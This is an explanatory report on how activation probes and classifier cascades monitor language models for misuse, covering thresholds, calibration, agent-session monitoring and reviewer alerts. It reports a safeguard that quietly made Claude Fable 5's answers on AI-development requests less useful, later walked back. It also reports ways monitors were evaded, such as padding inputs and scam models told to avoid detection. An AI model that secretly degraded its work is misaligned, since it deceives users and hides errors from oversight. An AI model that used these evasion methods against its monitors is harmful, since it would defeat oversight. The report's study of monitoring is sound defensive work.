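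In the cascade of two language models, the first stage used about a third as much compute per run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three-quarters of the cascade's compute, so escalating half as much would have reduced the total by only about 12%.

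A probe adds almost no computation, because Claude computes the activations anyway. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter language model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. With a probe as the first stage, escalating 5.5%, the total falls to about 0.055. That is an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reduction they report. The total now depends almost entirely on how much the probe escalates, so a threshold that escalated 11% would double it.

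### Why long inputs defeated earlier probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since deployed probes based on this work. They score only the user's input, so a decision can come before the model starts to answer, but they cannot detect harm that appears only in the answer.

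Users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, such as an entire codebase. Training a probe on inputs of that length cost 22 times as much as on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones, but the usual designs failed.

One common probe design averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and harmless text scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 4.5. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. An attention probe, which learns to give important tokens more weight, has the same weakness in milder form, because small weights on 900,000 tokens still add up.

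Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution but can cause false alarms on long inputs, which have so many tokens that one is likely to score high by accident.

Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests a design that computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A short harmful passage can fill a whole stretch, while a single odd token has less influence.

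| Classifier | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

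Short tests and low false positive rates on long inputs would have made the first two probes look safe. Only a test with long harmful inputs showed that they had almost stopped working. The method in the third row resembles the smoothing in Anthropic's system, but Anthropic's probe uses every layer and is trained with smoothed scores, so the 13.6% may not apply to it.

The chosen probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful only over several messages, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Neither company's safeguards fully prevent deliberate evasion. Testers found one high-risk weakness in Anthropic's final system in about 1,700 hours, and Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

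### When Google's probe hands over to a language model

Anthropic's probe can pass an exchange or escalate it to a second stage, but it cannot refuse one on its own. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes requests that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as harmful without another check. It sends requests that score in between to a language model, whose answer replaces the probe's.

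This is the middle band from Chow's rule. Kramár and colleagues first tried a band of equal width on both sides of the probe's normal threshold. This worked, but it meant assuming that the probe is equally unreliable in both directions. They then tried all pairs of thresholds on held-out data and kept those with the lowest error at each cost.

To compare the pairs, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to rates, not to single cases. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a rise of one percentage point in the miss rate adds one missed case, while the same rise in the false positive rate adds about 10,000 false alarms. Even with the tenfold weight, one miss then counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. The researchers gave false alarms on harmless security questions a much lower weight because they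 considered an occasional mistake there acceptable.

By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% when it checked every request. The chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Gemini, the two together had a lower error than either alone.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a pair can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Handing over 8% of requests of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone, so the cheaper pair probably hands over fewer or shorter requests. The saving is large either way, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because most of the confidence intervals overlap.

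Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the language model raised the error, because it got some wrong that the probe had got right. The larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost. On the test data, Pro missed more of the harmful requests, although it raised fewer false alarms.

The 8% is a poor guide to the real workload because the test data contained many attacks and many harmless questions that resembled them, while most real requests have nothing to do with security. Anthropic's 5.5% comes from live traffic, so it is a better basis for planning, though only for Anthropic's topics and threshold.

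### Agent sessions scored as they run

An AI agent may work for hours between a user's messages, running programs and reading files. Harm can begin at any step, so an alarm at the end of the session comes too late. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Reflection AI, describes a probe for this setting. It guards the company's own model, Beam, by scoring every token that Beam reads or writes.

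The probe keeps a small memory that it updates at each token, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one. If a user makes a harmful request and Beam refuses, the score should then fall back below the threshold so that the session can continue.

The researchers had a language model divide about 52,000 training sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk by working through a series of policy questions. They used these labels to train the probe to detect where harm begins and ends. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same chunks as text, caught 72.7%.

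The comparison leaves out the hardest cases, because a chunk got no label if the policy questions led to conflicting answers. The tests by McKenzie and colleagues also cover mostly clear cases.

Long sessions make false alarms more likely, because each chunk is another chance for one. A probe that wrongly flags one harmless chunk in 1,000, independently each time, would interrupt about 2% of sessions with 20 chunks and 18% of those with 200. The researchers therefore counted alarms by session when they set their thresholds. On the test data, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, many of them about security. It flagged 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. Language models that read each of these coding sessions as a whole flagged at most three.

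Language models also raised fewer false alarms on single requests. At the stricter of two settings, three of them flagged 0.1 to 0.3% of harmless security questions, while the probe flagged 2%. But they caught fewer harmful requests, 53 to 62% compared with the probe's 68%. The probe works without a second stage, but these figures suggest that adding one could clear many of its false alarms.

The researchers also measured the delay caused by holding back each token of the answer until the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing a processor with Beam, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five processors instead of four, so output per processor fell by about 20%. Either way, users wait at most about a tenth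 of a second longer, which few would notice.

### Requests that go to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it introduced a milder response than refusal for uncertain cases, called a fallback. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model, an older and less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The older model was at first Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions.

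That is far more than the 0.05% in the shadow deployment, but the figures are not directly comparable because one counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges, and the other counts single exchanges about a narrower set of topics. A milder response also justifies a lower threshold. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, gives an idea of how much milder the response is. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% when its safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8.

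If the diverted tasks were about as hard as the others, the fallback lost just under a quarter of the successes, while refusal would have lost all of them. So suppose F drops from 20 to 5 in the earlier example, where M, the loss from a miss, is 1,000. The threshold for acting without review, F/(F + M), then falls from about 2% to 0.5%. More people get the weaker answer by mistake, but each loses less than they would from a refusal.

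Anthropic did set the threshold low on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model. Anthropic later divided security requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
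| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from errors |

Blocked requests in any group can go to the weaker model. The groups mean different things, but Fable has only two responses to them, so much of the grading has no effect on how it responds. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases in the second group differ in who is doing the work and with what permission. A better classifier would not solve this, because the text of a request rarely proves either.

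A better classifier did help in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every question. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly reach Fable, but those about virology or drug design still do not. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic added a classifier in June that flags harmless coding requests more often, after an outside report of a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards still triggered more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

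Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules and also covers Fable 5.2. Security requests fall back to Opus 4.8, and biology requests to the newer Opus 5. The weaker fallback model has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger a fallback with text someone else wrote. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

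A false alarm can cost the user money too. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the user pays for the part already written and, if automatic switching is on, for the replacement. If it blocks the answer before any output, Anthropic charges only in the areas where it says its false positive rates are lowest, such as biology. It charges for these blocks to make repeated attempts to get past the safeguards more expensive.

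Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. If a request seemed to concern the development of advanced language models, Fable would still answer, but the safeguard made the answer less useful. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After two days of criticism, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's admission that "we made the wrong tradeoff". These requests now fall back openly to Opus 5.

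Besides breaching trust, hidden weakening keeps users from reporting false alarms, because they don't know that a classifier has flagged them. They may blame the model for a poor answer instead. Anthropic would have lost one of its main sources of information about false alarms in the cases where users had no other protection against them.

### Human review behind the filters

People do review some conversations, but more slowly. Anthropic keeps business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests or accounts. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read this data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation for potential harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records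 each access.

Customers can learn from the policy who may look and under what conditions, but not how many reviewers there are, how many flags they read, how quickly they decide or how often they find that the software was wrong. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can work out the precision of the flags or whether the team has enough time for each one. Similarly, the figures from the shadow deployment show how many escalated exchanges the second stage cleared, but not how many of those were harmful. Kramár and colleagues describe a handover from the probe to a language model, but none to a person.

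Some customers don't want Anthropic's staff to see their conversations. Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may read certain records. For them, Anthropic has developed a version in which its software looks for misuse and sends the flags to the customer's own staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a human reviewer "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". The customer's staff know who the user is and what the job requires, which Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess. But they may be reluctant to report a colleague or their employer, and if the employer is misusing the model, the flags go to the organization responsible for the misuse.

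Security professionals whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filters can apply for wider access. Anthropic asks each organisation to apply once and aims to answer within seven business days. The application lets Anthropic consider who the users are and why they need the model, which a classifier can't establish while the model is writing an answer. While they wait, applicants have to rely on the weaker model for blocked requests.

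## An audit of alarm thresholds for activation probes

Anthropic knew how many exchanges its thresholds would flag because it had tried them on live traffic. An operator setting a new threshold has to predict that number. In October 2026 Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud published *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of how well such predictions work for probes. In four tests, Gao fixed each threshold before applying it to new data. Several probes had a high AUROC, but none met all of Gao's requirements for a working alarm.

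### Same AUROC, different alarms

AUROC reflects the whole ranking of cases, but an alarm with a 5% false positive rate depends mainly on the few harmless cases that score highest.

Suppose two monitors each score 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations. Monitor A scores ten harmless conversations above all the harmful ones and the other 90 below them. Monitor B scores 90 harmful conversations above all the harmless ones and the other ten below them. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the operator allows at most five false alarms, monitor A catches no harmful conversations and monitor B catches 90.

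A change that lowers AUROC can improve an alarm. Gao retrained a probe with a focus on false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of positive cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on data Gao had already examined. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

### What counts as one alarm

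A false positive rate also depends on the alarm unit, such as a step or a whole task. As with the agent sessions described earlier, a task with more steps is more likely to raise a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with a 5% probability, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless steps is 1 − 0.95^n. For ten steps, that is about 40%.

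| Steps in the task | Tasks with a false alarm, at 5% per step | Rate per step that would keep tasks at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.26% |

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of steps, and each task has ten steps. If an odd file name triggers the monitor at every step of the same few tasks, 5% of tasks are flagged, but if each false alarm falls in a different task, 50% are. An operator therefore cannot work out from the per-step rate alone how many tasks reviewers will have to open.

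The solution is again to count by whole task. The operator takes the highest score in each harmless task and chooses the threshold from those maximums. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does the same for single answers and conversations, counting one alarm if any step crosses the threshold. *ConfGuard* (2026) is a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, with a target false alarm rate of 5%. Thresholds set on separate stretches of data gave a rate of 9.8% on machines that ran until they failed, while thresholds set on each machine's whole history met the target.

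The right unit is whatever the reviewer opens or the system interrupts. In one of Gao's tests, an agent's ten attempts at each task count as one unit. That suits a system that retries tasks, but the results don't apply directly to an agent that tries each task once.

### Certifying a threshold from harmless examples

Calibration here means choosing a threshold on held-out data. Let α be the highest false positive rate the operator will accept, and δ the accepted risk that the threshold's true false positive rate exceeds α. The operator collects m independent harmless units and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm.

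Somewhere on the scale is a score that exactly a share α of all harmless units exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all m units happened to fall below that score. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance that they all do is (1 − α)^m. This must be no more than δ:

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ

m × log(1 − α) ≤ log δ

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The sign turns round in the last line because log(1 − α) is negative. For a 5% limit held with 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05. The result is 2.996 / 0.0513, or 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 harmless units. Stricter limits need many more:

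| Limit on false positives | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The last row is the share of traffic that Anthropic's cascade marked for refusal. The units must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one unit. They must also come from the same population as the cases the alarm will be used on.

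With only 59 harmless units, the threshold has to be very high. Its false positive rate would average about 1.7%, well below the 5% limit, and a lower rate usually means more missed cases. More harmless units allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold with 100 units, and the twelfth-highest with 372. The calculation uses no harmful examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch anything.

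An operator can also accept a weaker guarantee, a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues compare such limits with high-confidence ones. Nineteen harmless units are enough for an average of 5%, because a twentieth harmless unit is equally likely to take any place in the ranking and so has a one-in-twenty chance of scoring highest. But an operator usually has only one calibration set, and with 19 units there is a 38% chance that the actual rate is above 5%.

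Average limits can work reasonably well when the data come from the same source. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, set a 10% limit this way for monitors that predict when an agent will fail. On test runs from the same benchmarks, the monitors' false alarm rates were roughly 7 to 13%.

### Four tests

Gao tested four kinds of prediction, only some of which concern harm directly:

- whether a user's message is high-stakes, on the data that McKenzie and colleagues used
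- whether a small language model will refuse a request, before it writes anything
- whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output
- whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task

The table gives the false positive rate on new data in brackets after each detection rate. The first two rows show a probe combined with a text classifier, and the others show a probe alone.

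| Test | Harmless units for calibration | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Hidden instructions, probe on all tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| Hidden instructions, probe on last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
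| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

Three different problems explain these results, and each needs a different remedy.

The browser test had only 23 harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit or the 59 needed for a 5% limit, so the system raised no alarms. It would have scored perfectly in a report that listed only false alarms. The test set contained 2,237 recorded moments before an action, but many came from variants of the same few tasks, so recording more moments would not have helped. If Gao had used the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold anyway, the chance of breaking the 10% limit would have been about 9%, and the chance of breaking the 5% limit about 31%.

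In the first two tests, the main problem was that too many positive cases scored no higher than the most suspicious harmless ones. Gao had required 80% detection at both settings, and neither monitor achieved this. Cautious thresholds explain some of the shortfall. But in the refusal test, dropping the 95% confidence requirement raised the probe's detection at the 5% setting only from 72% to 75%, so more calibration data would not have been enough to reach 80%. Caution probably lowered detection more in the high-stakes test, which had far fewer harmless units.

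The probes were still useful in these two tests. At the 5% setting, adding a probe to the text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

Separation was much worse in the test with hidden instructions. The probe that averaged all tokens caught none of 38 positive cases at the 5% setting, even though its AUROC was 0.922. That AUROC compares single attempts, but the threshold had to exceed the highest scores from whole cases, each with up to ten attempts. A harmful attempt could therefore score higher than most harmless ones and still not raise an alarm.

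The same test also showed a change between calibration and use. At the 10% setting, the last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. A text-based monitor and a combination of the two each raised 15, or 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probe would have raised that many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may explain the difference. To fix this, the operator needs examples that resemble the new cases, not more of the old kind.

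A low overall false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one part of the traffic. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. These percentages are imprecise because there were only two false alarms in total. Still, users of one service could face most of the interruptions while the overall rate stays within its limit.

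### Thresholds on new users and updated models

Other researchers have found similar changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They allowed a false positive rate of 5% on a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model.

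The harm from applying an alarm threshold to a new subject varies widely. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set thresholds to a 5% false positive limit and moved them between 20 subject areas. The false positive rate after a move was typically 7%, but it was at least 26 to 31% in the worst one in twenty moves. The probes still ranked cases almost as well as before.

A guardrail that raises no false alarms during calibration can still raise many afterwards. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail that compares texts flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. If the replies were independent, the formula above would put the false-alarm rate at no more than about 1.6%. On replies to new kinds of request, the guardrail wrongly flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another.

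A model update can raise a probe's false positive rate even when the users stay the same. If the update raises all of the probe's scores by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but harmless cases that were just below the threshold now exceed it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main comparisons, so a routine AUROC check would have missed the problem.

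Updates can also damage a probe's ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of comparisons. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in about 2%. Duan repaired the probes by mapping the new activations back to the old ones, without new labels. When Shire and Kim tried such repairs, the AUROC held up, but the false positive rate often stayed far from its target. A repaired probe's threshold therefore still needs to be checked.

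Resetting the threshold works better for that purpose. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through each updated model and used the new scores to reset the threshold. This restored the false positive rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase. The method needs no harmful examples, but it cannot detect changes in what users ask because it relies on stored prompts.

Certified limits hold when the test data match the calibration data. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) certified alarms for computer-using agents with 95% confidence and tested them on 200 random splits of the same runs. The false positive rate exceeded its limit in 2 to 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% allowed. The false positive rate tripled when a different model took over the agent's planning.

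Cautious thresholds can tolerate some changes in the data. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, applied thresholds certified on one set of documents to another. The error rate stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 such moves because it had started well below that limit. However, cautious thresholds can be inefficient, and the formal guarantee no longer applies after a move.

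### How far the audit can be trusted

Gao's samples are too small to show how often probes fail in general. With none of 38 cases caught, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%. Gao labelled the evidence from that test insufficient because it fell short of the planned minimum of 40 positive cases. The rise from 10% to 18.7% is better supported, since the 95% confidence interval for the 18.7% figure runs from 10.6% to 29.3% and so excludes 10%.

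The refusal and agent tests used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, and the probe in each agent test read a single layer. Larger models or probes that read every layer might separate cases better. The test with hidden instructions used only one kind of attack. Gao chose the tasks individually, so they are not a random sample of what monitors have to detect.

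The results also depend on the choice of ten attempts. When Gao counted single attempts instead, the combined monitor's detection at the 10% setting ranged from 0 to 96%, depending on which of the ten was used. These results are too unstable to predict how the monitor would perform in a system that tries each task once.

Gao is the only author. Others can use the published material to recalculate the results from saved scores, but not to rerun the agents or retrain the probes. Gao had also seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal tests, so those two tests are weaker evidence than tests planned in advance.

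Finally, the audit counted false alarms but did not record how long people need to clear them, how often they clear them correctly, or how much harm a wrongful interruption does. The 80% detection requirement was Gao's own choice, and a first stage that uses little compute might be worth using even if it falls below that rate, provided the second stage is good.

### From one threshold to two

Gao tested one threshold at a time, so any conclusion about a middle tier is an inference. A middle tier needs two thresholds, and each requires different evidence.

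Harmless examples are enough to certify the upper threshold and to limit how many harmless cases reach reviewers. We cannot use them to determine how many harmful cases fall below the lower threshold and go unreviewed.

The operator can use the same formula with harmful examples to certify the share of harmful cases that pass. At least 59 independent harmful cases are needed to show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmful cases fall below the lower limit. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 590,000 conversations to contain 59 harmful ones. Staged attacks are easier to collect but may not resemble real ones. To be 95% confident in two limits at once, the operator can allow each a 2.5% risk of failure, which raises the minimum for a 5% limit from 59 examples to 72.

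If a monitor separates harmful from harmless conversations poorly, the middle tier can become too large for people to review. Suppose an operator used the two thresholds from the refusal test as the tier's limits, and a harm monitor performed as well as the probe did in that test. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the middle tier would contain about 67,000 harmless conversations and only six harmful ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 5,500 hours. A second-stage classifier could do that work, but widening the tier for human reviewers would achieve very little.

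A change in scores affects both limits. If scores rise, harmless cases move from the pass tier into review and from review into automatic action. At the worst rate that Shire and Kim measured, flags on a million harmless conversations would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000, and reviewers would notice the increase immediately. If scores fall, harmful cases pass and the review queue shrinks, so the system appears to be working better.

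Some direct evidence shows that a review band can shrink as errors increase. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) uses two thresholds to sort legal clauses into two automatic bands and a review band. On the data used to choose the thresholds, one model left about 3% of clauses for review and made errors in 0.17% of its automatic decisions. On new data, it left 1.4% for review, and the error rate rose to 1.2%. A team that tracked only the size of its queue would have missed the extra errors. An unexplained fall in the number of reviews is therefore as good a reason to recheck the thresholds as a sudden rise.

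## What reviewers can judge from a probe-level breakdown

Thresholds determine which cases a reviewer sees, and the information in each alert affects how well the reviewer judges them. An alert might contain only the conversation and a single score, such as 0.87. It might also include a probe-level breakdown showing which probes fired, how strongly, and where in the text.

A breakdown adds little when a reviewer can read the whole conversation in a minute. It could save much more time on an agent session with hundreds of steps, or let a security team sort alerts from customers who don't want outsiders to read their transcripts. But highlighted words can also lead a reviewer to believe that a false alarm is real.

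### One alert from activations to rule

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects 23 small concepts, called "cognitive elements", in a model's activations. Some are topics, such as taxation. Others are things the chatbot does, such as threatening someone, or things it tells the user to do, such as clicking a link. Written rules combine the elements into alarms.

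| Alarm | Elements that must be present |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | Threatening, and taxation |
| Phishing | Creating content, and any of: telling the user to click, telling the user to provide something, personal information |
| Election propaganda | Creating content, and electoral politics |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information, payment tools, and any of seven instructions, such as "buy" or "send" |

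GAVEL takes the idea of shared, readable detection rules from computer security, where teams share such rules for tools like Snort and YARA. An operator can change a GAVEL rule without retraining the detector, as long as the detector has already been trained to detect every element in it. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* covers GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat security conference in 2026.

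To train the detector to recognize threats, the researchers collected about 300 short threatening texts. They prompted the monitored model to think about making threats while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They did the same for the other elements, so they could train a tax scam detector without any examples of tax scams.

Suppose a criminal sets up a chatbot to pose as a tax officer. It tells a victim that he owes back taxes and that the police will arrest him unless he pays today. The alert then develops in five steps:

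1. At each token, GAVEL takes the output of the model's attention, the part that draws on earlier tokens, from a block of middle and later layers.
2. A small neural network reads these numbers in segments of five tokens and outputs 23 probabilities, one for each element. To a reviewer, each output works like a separate probe.
3. Each probability has its own threshold. Taxation crosses it at "back taxes" and threatening at "arrest".
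4. The system marks an element as present if any token in a set window has crossed the threshold. In most of the experiments, the window was the whole conversation.
5. Both parts of the tax-scam rule are now present, so the alarm goes off.

Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that the system could then stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations. In a graded alarm, it could also send the case to a reviewer. The monitoring adds about 0.2 milliseconds per token, less than 1% of the model's running time.

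The reviewer would see the name of the rule and the conversation, with the tokens for each element of the rule in a different colour. Rozenfeld and colleagues illustrate their display with an excerpt from a tax scam, in which the colours mark taxation, personal information and attempts to build trust. The rule requires a threat, but none is marked in the excerpt, presumably because it came elsewhere in the conversation. A reviewer who saw only this excerpt could not tell why the alarm had gone off, so a display should always include the passages that satisfied each part of the rule.

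Because the window is long, it also matters where each element appears. A user might ask for help with a tax return in the morning and with a gangster's threats for a short story in the afternoon. The rule fires because both elements are present. A reviewer who can see that the two passages are 80 messages apart can dismiss the alert in seconds.

GAVEL can also produce a graded score for a rule whose elements must all be present. It multiplies the probabilities of the k elements and takes the k-th root:

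rule score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

If taxation has a probability of 0.9 and threatening 0.1, the score is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. The score is also 0.3 if both elements have a probability of 0.3. In the first case, the model is clearly discussing tax and almost certainly not threatening anyone. In the second, both elements are doubtful. An operator who sets the middle tier by rule score would treat the two cases alike, and the reviewer would need the breakdown to tell them apart.

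### False alarms in ordinary conversations

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group in the test for racism. AUROC averaged 0.99, and no rule wrongly flagged more than 2% of its harmless conversations. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse, without the smaller elements, wrongly flagged 7% of harmless conversations on average and 35% in the phishing test.

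On conversations unrelated to the nine subjects, however, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the direct classifier. It flagged 8.8% of harmless conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges, and 0.8% from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The direct classifier flagged 3% of the UltraChat conversations and none from DialogSum. The elements seem to reduce false alarms on harmless conversations that resemble misuse but increase them elsewhere.

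UltraChat more closely resembles a chatbot's traffic. GAVEL's false-positive rate there is 8.8%, so a million harmless conversations would produce 88,000 alerts, which would take about 7,300 hours to read at five minutes each. If there were also 100 harmful conversations and GAVEL caught them all, about one alert in 880 would be correct. GAVEL would need a second stage before people reviewed its alerts.

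Part of the difference may come from combining rules, because false alarms accumulate across rules as they do across the steps of a task. Nine rules that each misfire independently on 1% of conversations would together flag 8.6% of them. Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that users will build a shared library of rules, as security teams have done. A rule that misfires on one harmless conversation in 1,000 would look excellent when tested alone, but 100 such rules misfiring independently would raise an alarm on about 9.5% of harmless conversations.

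The results for individual rules are also less certain than the averages suggest. The shopping-scam rule had a false positive rate of 0%, 4% or 14% in different experiments in the same paper, perhaps because the thresholds or data differed. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so the test conversations may be easier to classify than real traffic.

A readable rule lets anyone work out what it will miss. The tax-scam rule can't fire without an open threat, which a subtler scammer may never make. The rule caught about 86% of scams in the standard test but only 71% when the researchers told the scamming model to avoid detection, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught 91% of those. But when the researchers padded the scams with harmless text, GPT-4's recall fell from 96% to zero, while GAVEL's stayed at 86%.

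Reviewers who can read the rules can also predict where false alarms will come from. A student who asks for an essay on voting systems meets both conditions of the election rule, and a shop assistant bot that asks for a card number and an address before telling the customer to buy meets all three conditions of the shopping-scam rule. With only a single score from an ordinary probe, the team would have to discover these patterns from false alarms that had already occurred.

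### Rules over features that nobody chose

Rozenfeld and colleagues decided in advance which concepts to detect. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Nobody chooses the features in advance. A language model writes a description of each one based on texts that activate it.

In *GATEWATCH* (November 2026), Spanioli and David build probes from a handful of these features. Each probe is a rule that combines on/off features using AND, OR, NOT and similar operations. On 24 classification tasks, rules with an average of 3.8 features were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a probe with access to 16,384 features and 83.8% for the best probes on raw activations. However, the rules could read every layer and token, while the other probes read one layer at the last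 token. With the same access as the others, the rules were right only 74% of the time.

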